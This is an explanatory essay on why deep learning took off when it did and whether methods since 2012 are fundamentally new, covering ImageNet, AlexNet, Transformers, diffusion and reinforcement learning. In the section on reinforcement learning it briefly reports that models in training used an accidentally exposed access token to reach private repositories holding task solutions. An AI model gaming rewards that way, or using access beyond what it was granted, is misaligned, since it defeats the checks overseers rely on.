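F is what the two or three layers in the block compute. If F has a slope of 0.01, ten plain blocks in a row reduce the error signal to 10^−20 of its size. If each block also adds its input to its output, it multiplies the signal by 1.01, and ten blocks multiply it by about 1.10. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) derives the general result that a layer's gradient does not vanish even if the weights are arbitrarily small.

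He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), who introduced residual connections in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, doubted that the connections succeeded by fixing vanishing gradients. They trained plain and residual networks of 18 and 34 layers on the same photographs. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54% but lowered the residual network's from 27.88% to 25.03%. The deeper plain network did worse even on its training images, so memorizing those images does not explain its higher error.

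All these networks used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and He and colleagues checked that the gradients were a reasonable size. The problem they described was instead that gradient descent did not find a solution available to deeper networks. A 34-layer network could match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. With a residual connection, a block passes its input on unchanged when its weights are zero. Networks of up to 152 layers then trained well and won the main image recognition contest of 2015.

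Residual connections came three years after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, so their absence cannot explain why the breakthrough took so long. They matter more for the years that followed, when networks became much deeper.

### Slow computers

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether plain backpropagation could train deep networks given enough computing power. They trained five ordinary networks on MNIST, with two to nine hidden layers and up to 12 million weights. The networks used tanh units and simple random starting weights, without convolution or pretraining. Before each pass through the 60,000 training digits, the researchers slightly rotated, stretched and warped every image, so the networks almost never trained on the same image twice.

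The best network had five hidden layers and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35%. The previous best results, 0.39% and 0.40%, came from convolutional networks, one of them pretrained. A network with nine hidden layers reached 0.44%, so its depth did not prevent it from learning. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported 0.31% from combining several such networks.

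The new ingredient was a graphics card, a chip built to draw video games by doing many small calculations at once. It ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The best network took 114.5 hours to train and would have needed about six months without the card. Processors in the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so training on one would have taken ten years or more. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

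Cireşan and colleagues happened to choose good starting weights, so their result doesn't show that starting weights were unimportant. They drew the weights from between −0.05 and 0.05, which makes n × V about 0.83 for a layer of 1,000 units. Their version of tanh was a little steeper than the standard one, which raises the effective value to about 1.09, close to the ideal of 1. Good starting weights may well have been necessary, but Cireşan and colleagues chose theirs without using Glorot and Bengio's theory. Earlier researchers could therefore have found good weights by trial and error if each trial had not taken months.

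### Too little labeled data

Warping the images worked for digits because a slightly bent 7 is still a 7. Photographs vary in far more ways, and simple distortions can't turn a picture of one dog breed into a picture of another.

Nobody could have built the image dataset ImageNet in the 1980s, because it depended on image search engines to find pictures and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to label them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began the project in 2007, aiming to collect pictures of almost every kind of object that people commonly see. Her previous dataset had 9,000 images. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li and a student calculated that labeling millions of images with undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Hiring people through Mechanical Turk, which was then only a couple of years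 old, cut that to two years. ImageNet came out in 2009 with 14 million images, each checked by three people.

ImageNet alone did not produce a breakthrough. Li turned part of it into an annual contest. Support vector machines, a rival method with no hidden layers to train, won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 one.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with the network now known as AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with 60 million weights. They trained it with backpropagation on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among a system's five best guesses.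 AlexNet alone got 18.2% of the images wrong, and averaging the predictions of seven such networks reduced the error to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet's design was mostly old. LeCun had described a similar network in 1998 that had seven layers but only 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. The starting weights were simple random numbers, and the main 18.2% result involved no pretraining. The newer techniques were these:

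- Rectified units made training faster. In a smaller test network, they reached a given level of training error six times sooner than tanh units.
- Dropout kept the network from memorizing its training images, at the cost of about twice as many training steps.
- Random cropping and mirroring gave the network many versions of each photograph.
- Rescaling the outputs of neighboring units lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points.

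Krizhevsky and his co-authors reported that the network overfit badly without dropout, and also without the cropped and mirrored images, but they did not say how much the error rose. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the eight-point lead over the runner-up came from data, hardware or technique. In a 2017 prologue to the paper, they argued that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In an epilogue, they called Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient.

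### Modern technique on a 1989 network

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network and added the techniques one at a time, which the AlexNet team had not done. The 1989 network had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 small images. The original digits are probably lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking MNIST images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. His copy had an error of 4.09% on 2,007 test digits, close to the original's 5.00%.

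Karpathy then improved the network in steps, each of which kept the earlier changes:

| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Modern version of gradient descent (AdamW) | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Shifting images by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 1.59% |

More data helped too. The unmodified 1989 design, trained on a larger dataset of 50,000 images, had an error of 2.74%. Adding all the modern techniques reduced the error to 1.25%.

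On this task, changes in technique removed about 60% of the errors, while using seven times as many images removed only about a third. The biggest single gain came from shifting the images by one pixel, which requires no mathematics. The new loss function was the negative logarithm from the hot-dog example, which Glorot and Bengio also preferred to the squared error, citing a paper from 1988. Rectified units made little difference on their own, probably because the network was too shallow for the error signal to fade much. Karpathy chose the changes with 33 years of hindsight and judged them all on the same test digits, so his figures somewhat overstate the gains.

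The modern version needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He concluded that he could not have gone much further in 1989 without a bigger computer.

### Old algorithms and new datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross looked for the bottleneck by comparing dates. His 2016 essay for Edge lists six well-known advances. For each, he counted the years since the key algorithm first appeared and the years since the key dataset became available:

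| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles | 3 |
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Web and news text | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | Wikipedia and other texts | 1 |
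| GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Collection of Atari games | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that many important algorithms go unused in the literature until the right data appears.

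Wissner-Gross chose only six cases, all of them successes. A fair test would also include large datasets that led to nothing, and old algorithms that still failed when good data arrived. The ages of the algorithms and datasets also aren't comparable, because he dated each algorithm from its first publication, even though the winning system used a later variant, but dated Watson's texts from their latest update. If he had dated the Atari algorithm from 2013, when DeepMind first combined Q-learning with a deep network, it would have been as new as the dataset.

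Old algorithms could also succeed on new datasets if data had never been the obstacle. Researchers replace their datasets every few years, so almost any advance will use a recent one, while an algorithm stays in the textbooks indefinitely. In the Atari case, the games were decades old, and the new dataset was software that let a program play them. The comparison also leaves out hardware, and faster computers would produce the same pattern.

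### How much of the delay was avoidable?

Hinton's claim that computers were "millions" of times too slow is about right for recognizing photographs. Training LeCun's 1989 network took about 6 × 10^10 operations, which kept a Sun workstation busy for three days. Training AlexNet took at least 4 × 10^16, counting six operations per weight for each image. The workstation would have needed about 5,000 years to do that many. AlexNet's graphics cards finished in less than a week, so they were at least 300,000 times faster. The true ratio is several times higher, because convolution uses each weight at many positions in an image.

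Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade. At those rates, a 300,000-fold gain takes between 18 and 28 years, so affordable hardware for AlexNet should have arrived between 2007 and 2017. This estimate is crude because it treats a workstation and a pair of graphics cards as if they cost the same, but it suggests that the wait for affordable hardware explains most of the delay.

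Hinton's figure for data is less exact. The contest had about 165 times as many images as LeCun had digits, and only the full ImageNet collection was thousands of times larger. Still, ImageNet did not exist before 2009, and AlexNet followed three years later.

Missing technique seems to account for at most a few of the 26 years between the 1986 paper and AlexNet. Rectified units made a smaller test network six times faster to train. If they did the same for AlexNet, they were equivalent to about three or four years of hardware progress. Dropout and altered images made up for some of the missing data. Without these techniques, a similar result would probably have come a few years after 2012, but it could hardly have come before ImageNet even if researchers had had all of them since 1989.

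Karpathy's results suggest, however, that on a small task LeCun's team could have eliminated more than half of their network's errors in 1989 with their own workstation and data, if they had known what to try. Researchers in the 1990s missed improvements they could easily have implemented, partly because so few people were still working on neural networks.

Slow hardware also made good technique harder to recognize. A researcher can detect the fading signal in one of Glorot and Bengio's networks with a single forward and backward pass, which would have taken the 1989 workstation about two minutes. But the researcher has to train the network to find out whether better starting weights improve it. Glorot and Bengio trained theirs for 5 million updates of ten images each, and one such run would have taken the workstation nearly 200 years.

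## Have fundamentally new general methods appeared since 2012?

Since 2012, researchers have developed several general methods that let networks learn things earlier networks could not. All of them still rely on backpropagation and all have older ancestors, so whether they are fundamentally new depends on the standard. A reasonable test has three parts:

- The method changes how a system learns or what it can learn, and does more than cut the cost. FlashAttention fails this part because it leaves a Transformer's calculations the same.
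- It works in many domains with almost no redesign.
- It is not an older idea under a new name. A method can reuse old ingredients, but it fails if an earlier version already did the same job.

The third part can easily become too strict. Linnainmaa had described backpropagation in general form by 1970, so the 1986 version fails if any earlier derivation counts against it, but passes if the only thing that counts is an earlier demonstration that the method could teach hidden units useful features. Recent methods should be judged by that second standard too. The four best candidates are the Transformer, next-token pretraining, diffusion models and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

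### Attention and the Transformer

In 2014, a typical neural translation system had two recurrent networks. One compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other produced the translation from that list. Quality fell sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for every source word. For each word of the translation, their system scored all the source words, turned the scores into weights that added up to 1, and took the weighted average of the lists. This method, called attention, raised the English-to-French score from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

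Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. In their Transformer, each word has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The network calculates them by multiplying the word's current numbers by three sets of trained weights. Then it applies this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. With the three words "river bank flooded" and keys of four numbers, the calculation for "bank" might go like this:

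1. The query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key for "river" is (1, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a score of 4. Suppose "bank" scores 2 with its own key and 0 with the key for "flooded".
2. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0.
3. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. Suppose one number in each value has come to indicate water, and it is 1.0 for "river", 0.2 for "bank" and 0.8 for "flooded". The weighted average is 0.67 × 1.0 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.79.

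The result for "bank" contains information from "river", which later layers can use to distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank. The 2017 network ran eight such calculations in parallel in each attention layer, each with different weights. It also added a signal for each word's position, because the formula ignores word order. A model that has to predict the next word gives all later words a weight of zero.

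In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a 1,000-word text takes 999 steps to reach the last word. In a Transformer it takes one step, and the hardware can process all the words of a training text at once. But a Transformer compares every word with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. On English-to-German translation, the larger Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier combination of models, and needed about 30% as much training compute.

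Vaswani and colleagues made a fairly narrow claim to novelty. They believed theirs was the first system for converting one sequence into another that relied entirely on attention within the sequences, without recurrence or convolution. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) traced the idea back to a network Schmidhuber described in 1991, which learned to write into a second network's weights. They showed that attention without softmax amounts to writing each key and value into a grid of numbers in the same way, then using the query to read from it.

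Schmidhuber's 1991 network exactly matches only simplified versions of attention, apart from how the outputs are scaled. A standard Transformer stores every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. The 1991 network has a fixed-size memory, and its entries start to interfere with each other once it holds more of them than a key has numbers. The network is therefore closely related to the Transformer, but it could not have done the same job.

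The Transformer easily passes the second part of the test because researchers use it for text, images, sound and proteins with few changes. It does less well on the first part because much of its advantage is efficiency. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) estimates that it needs 10 to 50 times less compute at large scale. The Transformer is also an architecture rather than a learning algorithm.

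### Next-token prediction and learning from a prompt

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from those before it. The loss is the same negative logarithm as in the hot-dog example, and the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text.

Predicting the next word is an old goal. Shannon studied the predictability of English text in the 1940s, and Elman trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word in 1990. But when OpenAI scaled the method up in 2020, the resulting model, GPT-3, could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt labels the review "I loved it" as "foo", "Very dull" as "bar" and "Wonderful acting" as "foo", and then gives "A waste of time" without a label. The model will probably continue with "bar". It cannot have memorized this use of the labels, because whoever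 wrote the prompt made it up.

In-context learning happens when a model infers a rule from examples in its input. The weights stay the same, and only the temporary values inside the network change as it processes the examples. Gradient descent favors this ability during pretraining because many documents contain lists, tables and other repeated patterns. A model can predict the tenth entry in a list much better if it can work out the rule from the first nine.

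In 2026 OpenAI reported that its models' average loss per token on the company's internal code had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%. OpenAI stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

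In-context learning has predecessors too. In 2001 Hochreiter and two colleagues trained an LSTM that could then learn simple mathematical functions from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. They trained the network specifically to do this, on a narrow family of functions, whereas GPT-3 learned to do it for a wide range of tasks as a by-product of predicting text. So the training objective fails the third part of the test, but there is a good case that the general form of in-context learning passes all three. Its main limit is that the model loses what it has learned when the prompt is gone.

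### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates data, such as a picture, by gradually removing noise. To train one, a program mixes each training picture with random noise, and the network has to predict the noise. At one noise level, the mixture for each pixel might be:

noisy pixel = 0.8 × original pixel + 0.6 × noise

If the original value is 0.6 and the noise is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and predicts the noise. If it predicts −0.4 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.01, and backpropagation adjusts the weights in the usual way. Training covers every noise level, from almost clean to almost pure noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts. A written description can guide each step as an extra input.

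Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015, using mathematics from the physics of spreading particles. The models produced competitive images after Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training in 2020. Two of the underlying ideas are older. Aapo Hyvärinen showed in 2005 how to learn the direction in which data becomes more probable, and Pascal Vincent and colleagues trained networks in 2008 to repair corrupted inputs, mainly as a way to learn useful features. Generating data through many small repairs, starting from pure noise, was new.

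The 1983 Boltzmann machine had the same aim but needed slow, noisy sampling at every training step. A diffusion model can be trained with just a noisy copy of an example and an ordinary error measure at each step. Diffusion now works for pictures, video, sound and molecules. For text, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes diffusion add-ons that make generation up to 2.2 times faster. Diffusion arguably passes the whole test as a way of learning to generate data, although diffusion models still learn by gradient descent.

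### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Computer programs can check some kinds of answers. For the family of open models described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another such family, a program compares mathematical answers with known solutions and rewards code only if it passes every test. Other programs check whether a response follows formal instructions. The model tries a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

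*K2-Horizon* uses a common version of this method. It gives each attempt a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem and only the first is correct:

1. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.
2. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. Each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.
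3. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct answer more likely, in proportion to 1.73, and those of each wrong answer less likely, in proportion to 0.58.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer is a single token and the model initially gave each of the four a probability of 25%. The model calculates these probabilities by applying softmax to a score for each token. With a step size of 1, averaging over the four attempts raises the correct token's score by 1.73 / 4 = 0.43 and lowers each of the others by 0.14. The correct answer's probability rises to 37%, and each wrong answer's falls to 21%.

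If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, and K2-Horizon's training discards the group. The method therefore depends on pretraining. The larger K2-Horizon models choose among about 250,000 tokens, so a network with random weights would have roughly one chance in 10^54 of producing a particular ten-token answer and would almost never earn a reward. A pretrained model may solve a problem once in four attempts, which is enough to learn from. In Apertus 1.5, the smaller model's training took 480 weight updates and about a million attempts.

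Williams's 1992 method already made rewarded actions more likely, and it allowed the program to subtract an average reward. The version that compares answers within a group dates from 2024. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers therefore largely fails the third part of the test as an algorithm. Applying it to a pretrained language model did produce a new result, because the model learned to solve hard problems through long written reasoning.

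Researchers disagree about how much of that ability reinforcement learning creates. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as one of several ways to bring out abilities that pretraining has already produced. On that view, it adds little to what a system can learn. But OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning drastically increases what models can do without improving their average prediction of text.

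The method's need for a reliable check also limits how general it is. K2-Horizon's training uses another language model to judge web searches and office documents, and that model can make mistakes. Even a sound check can reward the wrong behavior. For example, an access token that the K2 Team had placed in the training environments accidentally gave the models access to the team's private code repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks.

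### How old are the parts of a 2026 model?

Leading companies keep most of their recipes secret, but the K2 Team has published the data, code and training logs for K2-Horizon. Its largest model has about 375 billion weights, uses about 23 billion of them for each token, and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of the more than 10^26 that the largest runs of 2025 likely used. The main parts of that model have these dates:

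| Component | Purpose | This version | Ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Calculates gradients | 1986 | General derivation, 1970 |
| AdamW | Sets the size of each weight's correction | 2017 | Stochastic gradient descent, 1951 |
| Next-token pretraining | Provides the main training goal | 2018 | Shannon's work, 1940s |
| Byte-pair encoding | Divides text into tokens | 2019 | Data compression method, 1994 |
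| Transformer | Connects positions in the text | 2017 | Attention in a recurrent translator, 2014 |
| Residual connections | Carry signals past each layer | 2015 | LSTM memory cells, 1997 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales values inside the network | 2019 | Layer normalization, 2016 |
| Rotary position embedding | Indicates word order | 2021 | Position signals in the first Transformer, 2017 |
| SwiGLU | Serves as the non-linearity | 2020 | Gated linear units, 2016 |
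| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when generating text | 2023 | Multi-query attention, 2019 |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Uses only some of the weights for each token | 2017 | Mixture of experts, 1991 |
| Group-relative reinforcement learning | Learns from scored attempts | 2024 | Williams's method, 1992 |

The dates for tokenization come from *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). The 1994 method compressed files and was unrelated to language models. Every version in the table except backpropagation dates from 2015 or later, but seven of the twelve ancestors are from before 2000, so someone could fairly use the table to argue that the model is modern or that it is old.

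*K2-Horizon* also introduces three new architectural components, but the largest model uses none of them. The most ambitious is Mixture-of-Value Attention, which combines four of 64 alternative ways of calculating each token's value. It helped a 36-billion-weight model nearly match an ordinary 32-billion-weight model while using about a seventh as many weights per token. This saves a lot of computation, but the model still learns in the same way.

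*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on AMD hardware that also combines attention with a mixture of experts, with training that runs from pretraining to reinforcement learning. TheSequence (2026) observes that almost every leading model still contains a Transformer and most of the headline improvements come from data, reinforcement learning, tools and other work around it.

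### New datasets or new ideas?

In 2025, the researcher Jack Morris made the best-known case against the novelty of recent methods, in the essay that Freethink reprinted. Morris traces the four breakthroughs to old mechanisms and new data, and suggests that if nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers might have used LSTMs or something else to learn from the web's text. On this view, the next breakthrough should come from an unused source of data, such as online video or robots, and probably not from better reinforcement learning or a new kind of network.

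People who train models have made similar observations. After a year of training generative models at OpenAI, jbetker (2023) reported in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that the models approximate their datasets to an incredible degree. *K2-Horizon* reports that changing only the mix of training data raised the average benchmark score of a 1.5-billion-weight model from 36.6 to 40.5. Its 36- and 32-billion-weight models, which have quite different architectures but trained on the same data, were only 1.2 to 3.7 points apart on four benchmarks. The two comparisons use different tests, but they suggest that changing the data can matter at least as much as substantially changing the design.

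Bias may also affect which work gets attention. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros recalls that data used to get little respect because researchers needed new algorithms to publish papers.

The main reply is that a new combination, or an old idea that has become workable, is an invention too. Morris's standard would also rule out most of the new methods of the 1980s, so by that standard no earlier period was a golden age either. Backpropagation, convolution and Q-learning all built on earlier mathematics or architecture, and LeCun's digit network became possible partly because the Postal Service supplied the digits.

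The data was also often available long before researchers had the methods and computing power to use it well. Google's translation system learned from web text in 2005, twelve years before the Transformer. Compilers could check programs decades before reasoning models learned from such checks. Josephson finds that the Transformer's advantage is small or absent at low compute, so an equally good idea in the 1990s would probably have looked like a failure.

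Models now also create much of their training data. About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic (written or rewritten by other models). It is hard to say whether this is a new dataset or a new method for producing one.

Morris is right that no recent breakthrough replaced the basic mechanisms of learning, but the stronger claim that almost any architecture would have done as well with the same data does not follow. OpenAI's prediction loss fell especially fast in 2026, and the company mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing. Because OpenAI does not say how much of that research concerned data, the drop does not refute Morris, but it is some evidence against the forecast that the next big advance would come from an unused source of data.

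### Old designs with equal tuning

Comparing an old method with a new one is misleading if researchers have worked harder on the new one. In 2017 Gábor Melis and two colleagues used an automatic search to tune several recurrent language models with equal care. The standard LSTM, then twenty years old, beat the newer designs that had supposedly replaced it. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference. The exceptions included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixtures of experts, all of which K2-Horizon uses.

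Other fields had the same problem. An article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes a 2019 test of seven neural recommendation systems, the kind streaming services use. Six failed to beat much simpler methods from years earlier once researchers tuned the older methods properly. Another study compared a dozen loss functions for image retrieval and found no gain in accuracy since 2006. TechSpot reports that the computer scientist Zico Kolter explained this by saying researchers have more incentive to invent an algorithm and adjust it than to tune an existing one.

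These studies show that many claimed advances were really differences in effort. They say much less about the Transformer, because neither Melis nor Narang compared it with a tuned LSTM. *ParaRNN* (2025) came closer with versions of the LSTM and of the GRU, a simpler gated network from 2014, that can process a whole training text in parallel. This removes one of the Transformer's main practical advantages. At about 400 million weights, the results in perplexity, where lower is better, were:

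| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 16.49 |
| Transformer | 17.00 |
| Parallel LSTM | 18.40 |
| Parallel GRU | 18.56 |

A perplexity of 17 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The LSTM was only about 8% worse than the Transformer. Mamba2, a state-space model from 2024, did better than both. State-space models are also recurrent, so the old idea of carrying a memory forward through the text remains competitive even if the LSTM does not. *M²RNN* (2026) attributes the LSTM's weaker performance mainly to its small memory. For the same number of weights, an LSTM carries forward a single list of numbers, while newer recurrent designs carry forward a grid.

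Optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight corrections, show a similar pattern. AdamW bases each weight's correction on that weight's recent gradients. Muon, which appeared in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a grid and evens out the correction across directions so that a few strong ones do not dominate. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford University tuned AdamW and its rivals with equal care. The best new optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW for a model with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Developers have since made different choices. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a very large training run with a modified Muon and no sudden jumps in loss, while all six K2-Horizon models used AdamW for pretraining.

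A new design can also do better than an older one when both are tuned equally. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, built Olmo Hybrid by replacing some of the attention layers in its Olmo 3 model with recurrent ones. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Ai2 kept the rest of the design close to Olmo 3 and matched the training speed, so the gain probably came from the architecture.

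This result counts against Morris's view that equal performance by two architectures on the same data is a sign that the data limits performance. Here a different architecture got considerably more out of each token. But the advantage only partly survived later training. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the finished hybrid was better than its predecessor on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning, and its developers did not yet know why.

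### New kinds of memory

Much of the recent work on architecture aims to replace the Transformer's ever-growing memory with one of fixed size. The difficulty is that a fixed memory has to overwrite old information. Schlag and colleagues found that simply adding each new entry works poorly, and proposed a correction instead:

new stored value = old stored value + write strength × (new value − old stored value)

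Suppose the memory holds 0.2 for a certain key, and the text now pairs that key with 1.0. The network calculates a write strength from the current word. If the write strength is 0.5, the stored value becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.6. Simply adding the new value to the old one would give 1.2, which matches neither.

Widrow and Hoff published this correction, called the delta rule, in 1960 to train a single-layer network. Schlag and colleagues used it inside a larger network to update the kind of memory that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. The rule updates the memory each time the model processes a token, and backpropagation trains the surrounding weights to use the memory well.

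This combination is now used well beyond small experiments. In Qwen3.8-27B, described in *One Byte, One Token* (2026), 48 of the 64 layers use a version called Gated DeltaNet and the other 16 use full attention. *Kimi Linear* refines the gates that control what the memory keeps, and reports better results than full attention in matched comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Kimi (2026) then used the refined version, Kimi Delta Attention, in its largest model. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that this model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but that figure combines the effects of the memory, other architectural changes, training and data.

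*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) tests a different use of recurrence. With about the same computation per token, a recurrent model with two layers predicted text as well as an ordinary model with sixteen. Like earlier recurrent networks, though, it can't process all the positions in a training text at once.

Researchers have tested these proposals at very different scales:

| Proposal | What it changes | Largest reported trial |
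|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | How the model stores earlier text | 2.8 trillion weights |
| Modified Muon | How gradients become weight corrections | 1 trillion weights, 15.5 trillion tokens |
| Mixture-of-Value Attention | How attention calculates values | 36 billion weights, 22 trillion tokens |
| Olmo Hybrid | The mix of attention and recurrence | 7 billion weights, 6 trillion tokens |
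| Parallel LSTM and GRU | How recurrent networks train | 7 billion weights, 138 billion tokens |
| Temporal recurrence | The balance between depth and recurrence | About 1 billion tokens |

The results at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence because an advantage in a small model can shrink in a large one, as Muon's did. The first two proposals have already worked in some of the largest open models. All six change the architecture or how training uses gradients, but they still calculate those gradients with backpropagation, which has been used to train every leading language model so far.

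## How fast have learning algorithms improved, and where did the gains come from?

Most new designs since 2012 save computation without changing the basic way of learning, so researchers usually measure progress by how much computation a new method saves. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much training compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 8 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 2 × 10^20, the gain is 4. If the gain is the same for larger runs, training with the new method for 8 × 10^20 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP with the old one.

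Better training data also lets a model reach the same score with less compute, and most estimates count it together with better algorithms. Software progress means the two combined. Estimates of its pace range from less than 2× to about 60× a year. Some of that spread reflects disagreement among researchers, but much of it comes from measuring different things.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained popular image-recognition networks to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. This is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year, and it would have cut AlexNet's five or six days of training to about three hours on the same hardware. The method is reliable because Hernandez and Brown ran the networks themselves, but it measures only the drop in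 compute needed to match a 2012 result.

Retraining hundreds of old language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used published results. They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A / (effective weights)^α + B / (effective training text)^β

The effective amounts are the real ones multiplied by factors that grow by a fixed percentage each year. If a factor grows by 25% a year, for example, 100 million weights in 2020 would be as effective as about 305 million in 2015. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8× a year, or about 22,000× over the whole period. Even so, Ho and his co-authors found that growth in compute had improved language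 models more than better algorithms had.

This pace is fast but not unique to AI. The same paper cites a review of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Software for it became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7× a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability on benchmarks instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, then related each model's ability to its training compute:

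ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared small and large models within three LLaMA families from Meta, because models in a family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

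each year. The result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family gives about 4× a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family about 20×, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1× to 50×.

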